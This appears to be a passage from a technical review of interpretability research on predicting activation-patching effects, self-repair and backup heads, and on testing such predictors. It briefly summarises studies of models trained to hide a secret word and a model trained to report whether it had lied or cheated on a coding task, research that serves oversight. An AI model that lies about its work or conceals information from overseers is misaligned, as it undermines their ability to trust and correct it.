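| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without $v$ | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
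| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

Each model predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did. The untrained models scored low, so the ability comes from training. This isn't surprising, since an ordinary language model has never been given a raw activation in the middle of a sentence.

Each model also predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did when the intervention was deleting a hint from a multiple-choice question. On Qwen3-8B's outcomes, Qwen reached 83.4% exact match and Llama-3.1-8B reached 58.1%. On Llama's outcomes, Llama reached 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Without fine-tuning, Qwen predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about two thirds of the test questions.

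Llama scored 63.8%, but its answer stayed the same in 63% of the test cases. An explainer that knew the answer with the hint could therefore have scored nearly as well by always predicting no change. Llama's F1 of 74.2 shows that it did learn to distinguish the two outcomes.

### What remains without the activation

The most informative rows in the patching table are for explainers trained without $v$. Li and colleagues retrained these explainers, so the drop in score doesn't come from removing an input they had been trained to use. Exact match for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.0 to 59.9, so an explainer with no information about what the patch would insert kept about 94% of the score.

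Leaving out the layers gave 65.0, and leaving out the token position gave 63.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the explainer can recover both from $v$ and the text, and another explainer trained to recover them was right in 98.7% of cases. But the experiments left out only one input at a time, so the explainer without $v$ still had the location of the patch.

The location alone is a strong predictor of a patch's effect. A rule that always predicts the more common training outcome for each of the 16 combinations in the earlier table is right on 74.6% of the 5,600 test cases for Llama-3.1-8B, with an F1 of 74.1. The explainer without $v$ scored 73.9, and the full explainer scored 77.5. Without the activation, the 8-billion-parameter explainer was therefore no better than a 16-entry lookup table at predicting whether the answer would change.

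The explainer without $v$ could also often name the new answer. If half of the Qwen test cases changed, a content match of 68.6% means that it named the right new answer in at least 37% of the changed cases, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five other options. This may be partly because the question can reveal the answer. In about a fifth of the changed cases for Llama, the patched token was itself the contrasting prompt's answer, which was among the listed options.

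Including $v$ added 4.1 points of exact match for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama, both several times the standard error. It could matter much more when the location alone doesn't determine the patch's effect. Suppose that, at the same token and layers, patching from the Rome prompt changes the answer and patching from a Madrid prompt doesn't. An explainer without $v$ has to make the same prediction for both, so it will be wrong about at least one. The test-set average doesn't show how well the full explainer handles such pairs, which would matter to an experimenter choosing between patches.

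The control also does not show that the explainer ignores the studied model's internals. The explainer began as a copy of that model, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the Paris prompt. Withholding $v$ removes the information about the contrasting run, but the explainer can still use these activations. They may be important, because Qwen without $v$ (59.9) still did better on its own outcomes than Llama with $v$ (54.1).

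### Privileged access or outside regularities?

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access, the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The alternative is that explainers learn regularities any observer could learn, such as that early patches to the subject usually change the answer. The lookup table shows that such regularities account for much of the score, but both explainers could learn them, so they don't account for why each model was better at explaining itself.

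A copy of the studied model has that advantage partly because it can produce the studied model's ordinary answer by answering the prompt, while an outside model has to learn where the two models' answers differ. The copy has a similar advantage with hints. The hint comes at the end of the question, and each token in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the copy has already processed the question without the hint when it reaches the hint.

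Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a related point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour. They accept that a model simulating its own forward pass has privileged access, but they don't count this as introspection, which they say requires the model to represent its own states as such. The distinction hardly matters for predicting a patch's effect, because the experimenter only needs the simulation to be accurate.

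Another source is the format of the activations. The same concept corresponds to unrelated directions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, so an outside explainer has to learn a translation before it can use $v$. Li and colleagues measured this effect in a separate task. They had explainers describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted the direction's activity on real text.

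On ordinary activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, while Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 when it had to learn the translation from scratch and 33.8 when it started with one already trained. The advantage therefore extends to any model with similar enough activations. It also reduces the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on one measure, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B.

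Explainers may also make little or no use of an inserted activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that answer questions about a model from its activations. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to read activations averaged 64% accuracy on six sets of factual questions, as did the same model given only the text. When the model reading the activations had knowledge that the studied model lacked, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

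*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that activations can supply information that the text doesn't. It used models separately trained to conceal a secret word (moon, ship or snow). The three versions of each model received identical text, yet descriptions of their activations named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. However, naming a hidden word is easier than predicting the effect of patching an activation into another run.

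### Follow-ups that change the prompt

Several 2026 studies train explainers on the outcomes of interventions, but they change the prompt instead of an internal activation. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) report the best evidence that a model can use its own computation to predict the result. In *Introspective Coupling*, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. Unlike in the earlier work, the explainer was also the model being explained, and its behaviour drifted during training while the labels stayed fixed, although a penalty kept the drift small.

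After training, some of the model's behaviour no longer matched the labels. In those cases, its explanations agreed with its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of personal conflicts and 63% for refusals. If the model had only learned regularities in the labels, its explanations should have matched its old behaviour better, as they did without the penalty.

Guo and colleagues also trained the model on arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, without labels for how a hint affected those answers. The model still correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint in 90.5% of cases. A version not trained on the nonsense questions predicted those effects only at chance. Because the answers were arbitrary, the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge about language models.

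The researchers then patched activations in the text shared by the original question and the request for an explanation. Patches that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and positions, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation reuses the computation that produces the answer. But each model was trained and tested on only one type of cue, and some results from a sweep of learning rates conflicted with the researchers' account of when the effect appears.

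*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no self-advantage on a broader task. An automated investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut an error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. The predictor was shown the original conversation and a proposed edit, and was asked a yes-or-no question: would the edit change the behaviour?

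Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 examples about each model. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. They suggest that a model's advantage in predicting itself may be fragile, or may need more data to appear when the task is more varied. The format may also have contributed, because both predictors could read the studied model's original response, so the outside model didn't have to guess it.

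The largest reported advantage over outside models comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or cheated on a coding task. Some of the training concerned edited prompts. The model's average AUROC on new tasks was 0.907 (0.5 is chance), while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model with no such training scored 0.828 from the transcript alone. It also had no access to Qwen's internals, so lack of access can't explain why the trained outside models did worse than it did. The training may have suited them badly.

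A later stage of training rewarded the model for predicting the effects of prompt edits and for answering multiple-choice questions about its own future responses. Training on both tasks raised the score from 0.719 to 0.823 when the model reasoned before answering, still below the 0.907 it reached without reasoning. These figures don't separate the effects of the two tasks, so the benefit of predicting interventions is less certain than the headline comparison suggests.

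Results on untrained self-reports also conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that when a model estimated its own sampling temperature (how random its word choice was), an outside model did equally well from the same text. A model seems most likely to have an advantage in predicting itself when it can work out the outcome by running part of the task. A patch in the middle of the network is harder to simulate this way because the explainer has to combine its own run with an activation from another run.

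### An expensive way to predict one patch

On short prompts, an 8-billion-parameter explainer uses more compute than patching an 8-billion-parameter model directly. A real patch runs the studied model once over roughly 25 tokens. The explainer reads those tokens and the rest of the question, then writes a sentence, so it processes at least twice as many tokens through a network of the same size. Both methods also need the contrasting run that produces $v$. The saving per prompt in the break-even formula is therefore negative, and no number of prompts makes up for the compute used in training.

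Long prompts could reverse this. If the text comes before the question, the explainer can process the text once and reuse the result for many questions, so each prediction only requires processing the few dozen tokens of the question and answer. A real patch near the start of a 2,000-token prompt requires recomputing almost everything after it. A small explainer for a much larger model would also save computation, but it couldn't be a copy of the studied model and would probably lose some of the self-advantage.

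Linear predictors and small neural networks take far less computation than the explainer. Even the largest network tested for vStream had about 27,000 times fewer parameters. Such predictors also score every component from one ordinary run, while the explainer needs a separate question for each patch. Small predictors have also worked for steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used boosted decision trees to predict whether steering would succeed, be too weak or be too strong. Their F1 was 0.68 to 0.74 for one kind of steering vector, but they also read activations from the steered run, so the intervention had to begin before they could predict its result.

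The explainer's main benefit is that it can name the new answer, but the CounterFact prompts list only six possible answers. A small classifier with six outputs, trained on $v$, the location of the patch and the activations from the ordinary run, could give the same information. Li and colleagues compared their patching explainers only with each other and with untrained models, so it is unclear whether a language model was needed. A language model is easier to justify when the outcome could be any word or sentence, because a classifier can't list every possibility.

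## What activations from one run can and cannot tell a predictor

In principle, a predictor could compute a patch's effect exactly from the activations of an ordinary run, the replacement value and the weights of the later layers. But a predictor is useful only if it takes much less computation than those layers do, so it has to work from part of the state, with a simpler formula and a limited set of training prompts. It learns an average over the cases it can't tell apart, and that average can be wrong for every prompt.

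### The recorded state determines the effect

Take a patch to one attention head. Let $h$ be the residual stream at every token just after the head has added its output, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes to it. Write $G(h)$ for the score that the rest of the network computes from $h$. The weights are the same with and without the patch, so

$$\Delta = G(h+\delta) - G(h).$$

The ordinary run supplies $h$, the ordinary and contrasting runs together supply $\delta$, and the weights define $G$. No cause is hidden, unlike in economic data, where two different systems can produce the same numbers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers who study networks know the whole causal model, down to individual parameters.

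Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked that the residual stream at one layer is enough to determine a model's output. They ran a small language model on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?" The model answered "Canberra", and its output probabilities matched those of the Australia run exactly. This held at all 30 layers of one model and all 24 of another. The outputs had to match, since the same weights process the same numbers, but the result confirms that no information reaches the output outside the residual stream.

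The argument requires the state at every token. Halfway up the model, the information that the answer is "France" may still be stored at the token "Paris", and a later head may carry it to the last token. A predictor that reads only the last token's vector would miss it. The predictor also needs the later layers' rules for positions and masking. When Qasim and colleagues recomputed the attention inputs of a Gemma model without its rules for local attention, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is chance. If the outcome is text sampled from the model, the effect also depends on the random draws.

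However, giving the predictor enough information is easier than computing the patching effect from it. The two prompts alone would be enough, because the model computes every activation from them using its fixed weights.

### Why exact prediction would save nothing

Suppose a predictor $P(h,\delta)$ gave the exact effect for every state and every change. Choose any reference state $h_0$ and measure its score once. Then

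$$G(h) = G(h_0) + P(h_0,\; h-h_0)$$

for every $h$. With one known number and one addition, the predictor would reproduce everything the later layers compute. It could take less computation than they do only if there were a shortcut for computing the same function, and nobody has found one for language models in general.

Prediction is easier in practice. In GPT-2 small, patching one head at one token can change that token's 768-number vector in at most 64 independent directions, and ordinary prompts produce only a small fraction of all possible states. A simple formula might be accurate for such patches on ordinary prompts, even though it would fail elsewhere.

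### Learning the average of what it can't see

Let $\phi$ be the features that the predictor reads, such as a few attention weights, and let $\mu(\phi)$ be the average effect over all training cases with those features. Among cases with the same features, $\mu-\Delta$ averages zero, so the squared error of a prediction $f(\phi)$ splits in two, as it did for noisy labels:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\Delta)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mu)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta-\mu)^2\big].$$

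The predictor can reduce only the first term, so its best output is the average, $\mu$. That average was the correct answer when the labels were noisy, but here every label may be exactly right and the average may still match none of them.

Each restriction on the predictor affects a different part of this equation. Leaving out features increases the second term, which would be zero if $\phi$ contained the whole state and the replacement value. If the predictor's formula is too simple to represent $\mu$, the first term stays above zero. Because $\mu$ is an average over the training prompts, changing the mix of prompts can change it.

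Suppose heads A and B can each produce the answer, and the score is 1 if at least one of them is active. A is active on every prompt, while B is inactive on 20% of them. Removing A lowers the score by 1 when B is inactive and by 0 when it isn't. A predictor that reads only A's activation has the same input every time, so it learns to output the average effect, 0.2. Its prediction is off by 0.8 when B is inactive and by 0.2 otherwise.

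The value 0.2 is the correct average effect of removing A over the whole task, but it doesn't show whether A matters on a particular prompt.

### When the topic stands in for the cause

Suppose the predictor also receives the prompt's topic as input. Of 100 invented training prompts, 20 are about sport and 80 are about geography. B is silent on 18 of the sport prompts and 2 of the geography prompts, which is still 20% overall. The predictor learns to output 0.9 (18/20) for sport and 0.025 (2/80) for geography.

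The next table gives R² on two large test sets with the same mix of topics as the training set. In the first, B is silent on each topic as often as in training. In the second, B is silent on 20% of the prompts on every topic.

| What the predictor reads | Same link between topic and B | No link |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A and the topic | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The topic-based predictor looks good on the first test, but on the second it does worse than always outputting 0.2. New prompts could break the link between topic and effect, and so could an intervention. For example, if someone ablates B on a geography prompt, removing A as well lowers the score by 1, but the predictor still outputs 0.025 because the topic hasn't changed.

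Reading B's activation solves the problem here partly because A is always active. If A can be silent too, the effect of removing A is $A(1-B)$, with 1 for active and 0 for silent. No weighted sum of A and B equals this. When all four combinations are equally common, the best linear formula using both activations predicts 0.75 where the effect is 1, and 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 in the three cases where it is 0. Every prediction is therefore off by 0.25.

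Even a single activation can hold information that a linear formula can't extract. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features that share one dimension and are rarely active together. Suppose a value of 3 means the first feature has strength 3, and a value of −3 means the second does. The formula $\max(0, a)$ recovers the first feature almost perfectly, but every linear formula leaves at least half of that feature's variance unexplained, no matter how much training data is used to fit it.

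### Backups that stay silent

In the invented example, B's activation shows whether B can replace A, because B is already working when A is removed. The documented cases in language models are harder to predict. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes overdetermination, where two sufficient causes act at once, from preemption, where the first cause stops the second from acting, as happens with backup heads. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and notes that components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so removing one still changes the output.

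Suppose a score is the sum of the outputs of three components, A, B and C. In the ordinary run, A outputs 1. B outputs $\max(0,\,1-2A)$, which is 0 when A outputs 1 and 1 when A outputs 0. C always outputs 0. In the ordinary run, B and C have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either has no effect. But if A were removed, B would fully replace it, while C would still output 0. A gradient estimate of the effect of removing A gives −1 instead of the true value, 0, because B doesn't respond to small changes in A.

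Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove the general result that no score computed from a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. This is consistent with the determinacy argument, because the weights in the example connect A to B. A predictor could use those weights, or learn from labels that removing A has little effect, but it can't distinguish B from C using only their own readings.

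They also measured the problem on IOI, the name-completion task, in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads supply much of the signal for the correct name in the output. Removing all three lowered the logit margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

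The best score based on the intact model ranked the eight backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.665. Comparing each head's ablation effect before and after removing the name movers raised this to 0.941. A score based on which heads are active together reached 0.93 without removing the name movers. Ordinary runs can therefore contain much of the evidence about backups, as long as the score relates components to one another. The co-activation score was less convincing in a second test, which removed eight heads along with the name movers and compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the real backups. Removing the score's top eight heads gave a margin further from that target than removing eight random heads did.

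### How regular is self-repair?

A predictor could allow for compensation if the compensation followed a rule. McGrath and colleagues found a fairly regular pattern when they ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect on the output accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated, so a linear formula based on one ordinary run would have predicted the compensation well. The relationship was much weaker in the early and last layers.

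The effects of ablating individual heads on ordinary text are less predictable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several model families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between that effect and the result of ablation. The neurons that compensated also varied by token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A predictor that learned each head's average rate of repair would be roughly right over a dataset but often far off on a single token.

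Part of this compensation is simple arithmetic. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the final rescaling before the logits leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the scaling 2% stronger. The logit then changes by

$$0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31,$$

not by −0.5. Rushing and Nanda suggest that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. A predictor can estimate this part from static activations, because the head's output and the final stream largely determine the new size.

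Other compensation comes from heads that normally lower the answer's logit. In *copy suppression*, a head lowers the logit of a name that the model is already about to output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair that follows the removal of GPT-2 small's name movers to two such heads. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress, so they lower the answer's logit less. The backup heads instead compensate by attending more to the correct name.

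Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair is of this second kind, a fixed opposition that is already present in the ordinary run. They had four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the verdict. The experiment changed that signal gradually, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E$ of other components at each step. The proposed rule is a straight line:

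$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ opposes the signal in the ordinary run and opposes it less as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The alignment between the components' weights helped rank the slopes by size, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but didn't give their sign.

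If the rule holds widely, a small formula could estimate the compensation from the weights and the amount of signal removed. So far the evidence from large models comes from one task with a one-word answer. The lines also describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so a component can have a stable average slope and still respond unpredictably on a given prompt. This is consistent with the large differences between tokens that Rushing and Nanda observed.

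### Scores that leave out the later layers

Many static scores measure what a component writes but ignore how later layers use it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared such scores with patching in two reward models, which rate a chatbot's responses during training. A reward model's output is a weighted sum of its final activations, so the reward can be split exactly into direct contributions from each attention layer and feedforward block.

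These contributions did not predict patching effects. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. On one pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the largest contributions came from the last three feedforward blocks, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects were all in the first two layers, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09.

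Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when a late block is lost. That can't explain the last block, which is followed only by a rescaling step and the final sum. Either the block adds about the same amount to the reward for both responses, so swapping its output changes little, or the rescaling offset the swap. The early effects are also suspiciously large. The two responses in a helpfulness pair typically differed in reward by 6.4, so a change of 30 suggests that inserting activations from a different text disrupted the model. Because each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, the exact values mean little. The evidence for a general mismatch is stronger, since McGrath and colleagues found that direct effects and ablation effects disagreed in most layers of Chinchilla, and Lieberum and colleagues found only a loose relationship in the 70-billion-parameter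 version.

Descriptions of what activates a component have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, compares two features (learned directions in a model's activations) that both respond to the word "green" and raise the logits of green-related words. Both are active when the prompt asks for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second has no effect. The second feature concerns colour codes. When the prompt asks for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

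The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out by ranking the candidates, and scored the correct feature's position from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
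|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, but the test was deliberately hard because the researchers had chosen the groups for their similar descriptions. With only ten groups, the differences are also uncertain. But the most useful addition was information about connections to later layers. Anthropic computed these connections from the model's weights and from how often features are active together, so a predictor could use them as inputs without further interventions.

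## Testing whether the predictor tracks causes or correlations

A good score on new prompts doesn't show that a predictor is faithful, because the associations in its training data usually hold on those prompts too. Stronger tests change one condition at a time until the association no longer predicts the real effect.

### Six tests in order of difficulty

The last column of the table covers predictors trained on the results of real interventions.

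| What changes | What passing shows | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | The predictor has learned more than its training examples | Many |
| The task | The learned relationship isn't specific to one topic or format | Only for hiding parts of the input |
| The components | Predictions come from a component's properties, not from a stored average for that component | None found for internal components |
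| The replacement value | Predictions hold for more than one kind of intervention | None found |
| How many components change at once | The predictor allows for interactions | Only for parts of the input and for synthetic networks |
| The later layers of the studied model | The predictor allows for how later layers use the component | None found |

New prompts are a weak test if they share a template with the training prompts and differ only in the names. Each template or subject should therefore appear in training or testing, but not both. Li and colleagues tested their patching explainers on new CounterFact prompts, so their results cover only the first row.

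The best evidence on how well predictors generalize to new tasks comes from those that predict the effects of input ablation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2's coefficients transferred from generic instructions to specific tasks. However, vStream lost much of its advantage over random scores when tested on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Testing on new components means excluding some heads or neurons from all training data. The closest published result is about describing components rather than predicting their effects. Li and colleagues tested their explainer for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,550 features it had not seen, and its descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, so the explainer was doing more than reusing the closest training description.

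A predictor can pass the fourth test only if it receives the replacement value as an input or if the two kinds of replacement have similar effects. Their effects often differ, as in the comparison of zeroing with patching in GPT-2 small.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that the replacement value can also change which explanation looks better. The paper compared circuits of equal size that automated methods had found in small transformers with known mechanisms. For ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time, the usual faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.4% of comparisons when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, it did so in 51.9%, about chance level.

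For joint interventions, the test sets should include components that back each other up, because random sets may rarely contain them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Slaying the Hydra*, from the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary patching, the name mover heads had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the researchers averaged over joint patches and stopped some later heads from compensating, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

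They stopped the compensation by pinning a later component, or holding it at its value from the run before the patch. Pinning is also a clean way to run the last test in the table. Without a patch, pinning a head at its ordinary value changes no activations, so the predictor's inputs stay the same. But when an earlier component is patched, the pinned head can't respond, so the true effect of the patch may change.

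In the earlier example of a silent backup, removing component A normally leaves the score unchanged because B takes over. With B pinned at 0, removing A lowers the score by 1. A predictor that reads only static activations must make the same prediction in both cases, so its two errors add up to at least 1.

Such a predictor cannot pass this test, however well it is trained, unless it also receives the later weights or a description of the edit as input. The test is still useful for other predictors because the size of their error shows how much their accuracy depends on the later layers staying as they were during training. In the nearest published experiment, Qwen3-8B's explanations followed its own changed behaviour, but the explainer changed along with the studied model, and the interventions were prompt edits.

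### The score a constant can reach

A predictor's score means little without baselines measured on the same held-out interventions. The most important baseline is each component's average effect on the training prompts, which is also the easiest to compute.

Suppose a test covers two heads. Patching head A has an effect of 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, while patching head B has an effect of 4 on half and 6 on the other half. The overall average is 3. The heads' own averages, 1 and 5, are each 2 away from it, which gives a variance of 4 between heads. On every prompt, each head's effect is 1 away from its own average, which adds a variance of 1 within heads. Differences between heads therefore account for 4 of the total variance of 5, or 80%.

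Now predict 1 for head A and 5 for head B on every prompt. Every prediction is off by exactly 1, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{5} = 0.8.$$

These two constants also rank the heads correctly on every prompt, but they don't depend on the prompt, so they can't help explain why the model behaved differently on one prompt than on another.

More generally, let $s$ be the share of the variance that lies between components. If the predictor gets every component's average right, then

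$$R^2 = s + (1-s)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the R² for the variation within components, from one prompt to the next. The table gives $r$ for $s = 0.8$.

| Overall R² | R² within components |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 |

Here, a predictor with an overall R² of 0.85 explains only a quarter of the variation between prompts, so reports should give both numbers. If some prompts have larger effects for every component, a predictor could also get a high overall R² by using a single constant for each prompt, without distinguishing between components.

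### Three more baselines

Comparing the full predictor with one trained on the text alone shows how much the activations add. The text-only predictor should be the same size, have the same training data, and still receive the name or location of the component. For the patching explainers, withholding the inserted activation reduced accuracy only slightly. But a text-only predictor may also track causes, since it can infer some of the activations from the text.

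Training the predictor on shuffled labels can reveal faults in the test itself. If the experimenter randomly reassigns the measured effects among interventions and retrains, the predictor should do no better than chance on correctly labeled test data. A higher score suggests that test labels leaked into training or that the score rewards something trivial, as it did for the random scores in the vStream experiments. Another useful check is to shuffle the labels only between prompts, separately for each component. This preserves each component's average, so in the two-head example a predictor trained this way would still reach an R² of 0.8.

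Comparing the predictor with the gradient estimate shows whether the training was worthwhile. Another simple baseline, for joint interventions, is to measure each component's effect separately and add the results. This takes one run per component and assumes that the components don't interact, so a predictor has to beat it before we can say it has learned interactions.

### Predicting pairs that nobody had ablated

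*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested predictions of joint ablations on synthetic networks with known structure. Each network had 24 components. Three were critical on their own. Three pairs were redundant, meaning either member was enough, and three pairs were complementary, meaning the pair contributed only if both members worked. The rest were components with a standby replacement, the replacements, and components with little or no effect.

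The damage $C$ from an ablation was the average squared change in the output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance. The interaction between two components was

$$J_{ij} = C(\{i,j\}) - C(\{i\}) - C(\{j\}).$$

If a working pair contributes 0.1, ablating either member of a redundant pair alone does no damage and ablating both does 0.1, so $J = 0.1$. For a complementary pair, ablating either member alone does as much damage as ablating both, so all three values of $C$ are 0.1 and $J = -0.1$.

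In the first experiment, Tomaszewski ablated each component on its own, ablated 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and ran 8 trials in which one component substituted for another. The predictor received general descriptions of the components, such as their connections and activity, but not their roles. The program ablated the held-out pairs only after the predictor was frozen, so the test results did not exist during training and could not leak into it. The table gives the mean absolute errors over 20 networks.

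| Method | All held-out pairs | Pairs held out because they interact |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the two single effects | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Predictor trained on single ablations | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| Predictor trained on singles and pairs | 0.027 | 0.028 |

Simple addition was nearly seven times as accurate overall as the best trained predictor, because most pairs hardly interact, but it was the worst method on the pairs that do. Tomaszewski concludes that a learned model is useful where effects don't add, and the last column supports this. But the predictor trained without pairs did better on those cases than the one trained with them. It may have predicted heavy damage for all pairs, which would also explain its large error on the pairs that hardly interact.

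The predictor trained on pairs learned something about redundancy, since it got the sign of the interaction right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs. For complementary pairs it was right only 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Tomaszewski doesn't know whether the descriptions, the choice of training pairs or the predictor itself caused this failure.

Two further experiments used 30 new networks each. Increasing the number of training pairs from 4 to 56 cut the error from 0.034 to 0.015 and raised the rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.88. Shuffling the pair labels raised the error from 0.014 to 0.074 and cut the rank correlation from 0.84 to 0.11. Simple addition had an error of only 0.004 on similar networks, so reporting only the shuffled baseline would have been misleading because it makes the predictor look excellent.

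The last experiment also used the predictions to choose, from six pairs, the one whose removal would do the least damage. On a scale where 0 is the best choice and 1 the worst, the predictor averaged 0.26, adding single effects 0.29 and random choice 0.38. The difference between the predictor and addition was not statistically significant. When the choice depended on redundancy, the predictor was almost perfect (0.01, against 0.33 for addition), but on ordinary pairs it was much worse than addition (0.21 against 0.006).

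These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the study averaged the damage over many inputs. It therefore provides evidence about unseen combinations of familiar components, but not about unseen components or how effects vary between inputs.

### Models with planted circuits

*InterpBench* (2024) offers a more realistic setting in which the mechanism is still known. It contains 86 small transformers, trained so that a chosen circuit carries out the task. Patching components outside the circuit should have no effect, even if their activity correlates with that of components inside it. A predictor that relies on correlation would tend to predict large effects for these outside components, so the benchmark could directly reveal that reliance. No published study appears to have tested a trained predictor of patching effects this way.

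The closest test is of CircuitLasso, which learns connections between components using only ordinary runs (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*). It fits each component's activation as a weighted sum of earlier activations, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and treats the nonzero weights as connections.

On 17 InterpBench tasks, CircuitLasso's circuits differed from the true ones by an average of 3.16 connections, compared with 3.61 for attribution patching applied to connections and 2.98 for a version with integrated gradients. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, while the gradient methods took 34 and 49. So in these models, correlations between activations identified the connections about as accurately as gradients did.

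That success may not carry over to larger models. When Yin and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst. They consider the link spurious and suspect that the two often occurred together in their sentences. If so, patching the hunger feature would leave the "-self" feature unchanged. They also warn against reading the fitted weights as exact causal effects.

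*InterpBench* describes its models as a worst-case check, meaning a method that fails on them can't be expected to work on a state-of-the-art model. Passing is less informative, particularly if the prompts contain few misleading correlations. To make the test harder, one could train the predictor on prompts where the activity of a component outside the circuit closely follows that of a component inside it, then test it on prompts where the two diverge.

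### How many held-out interventions a claim needs

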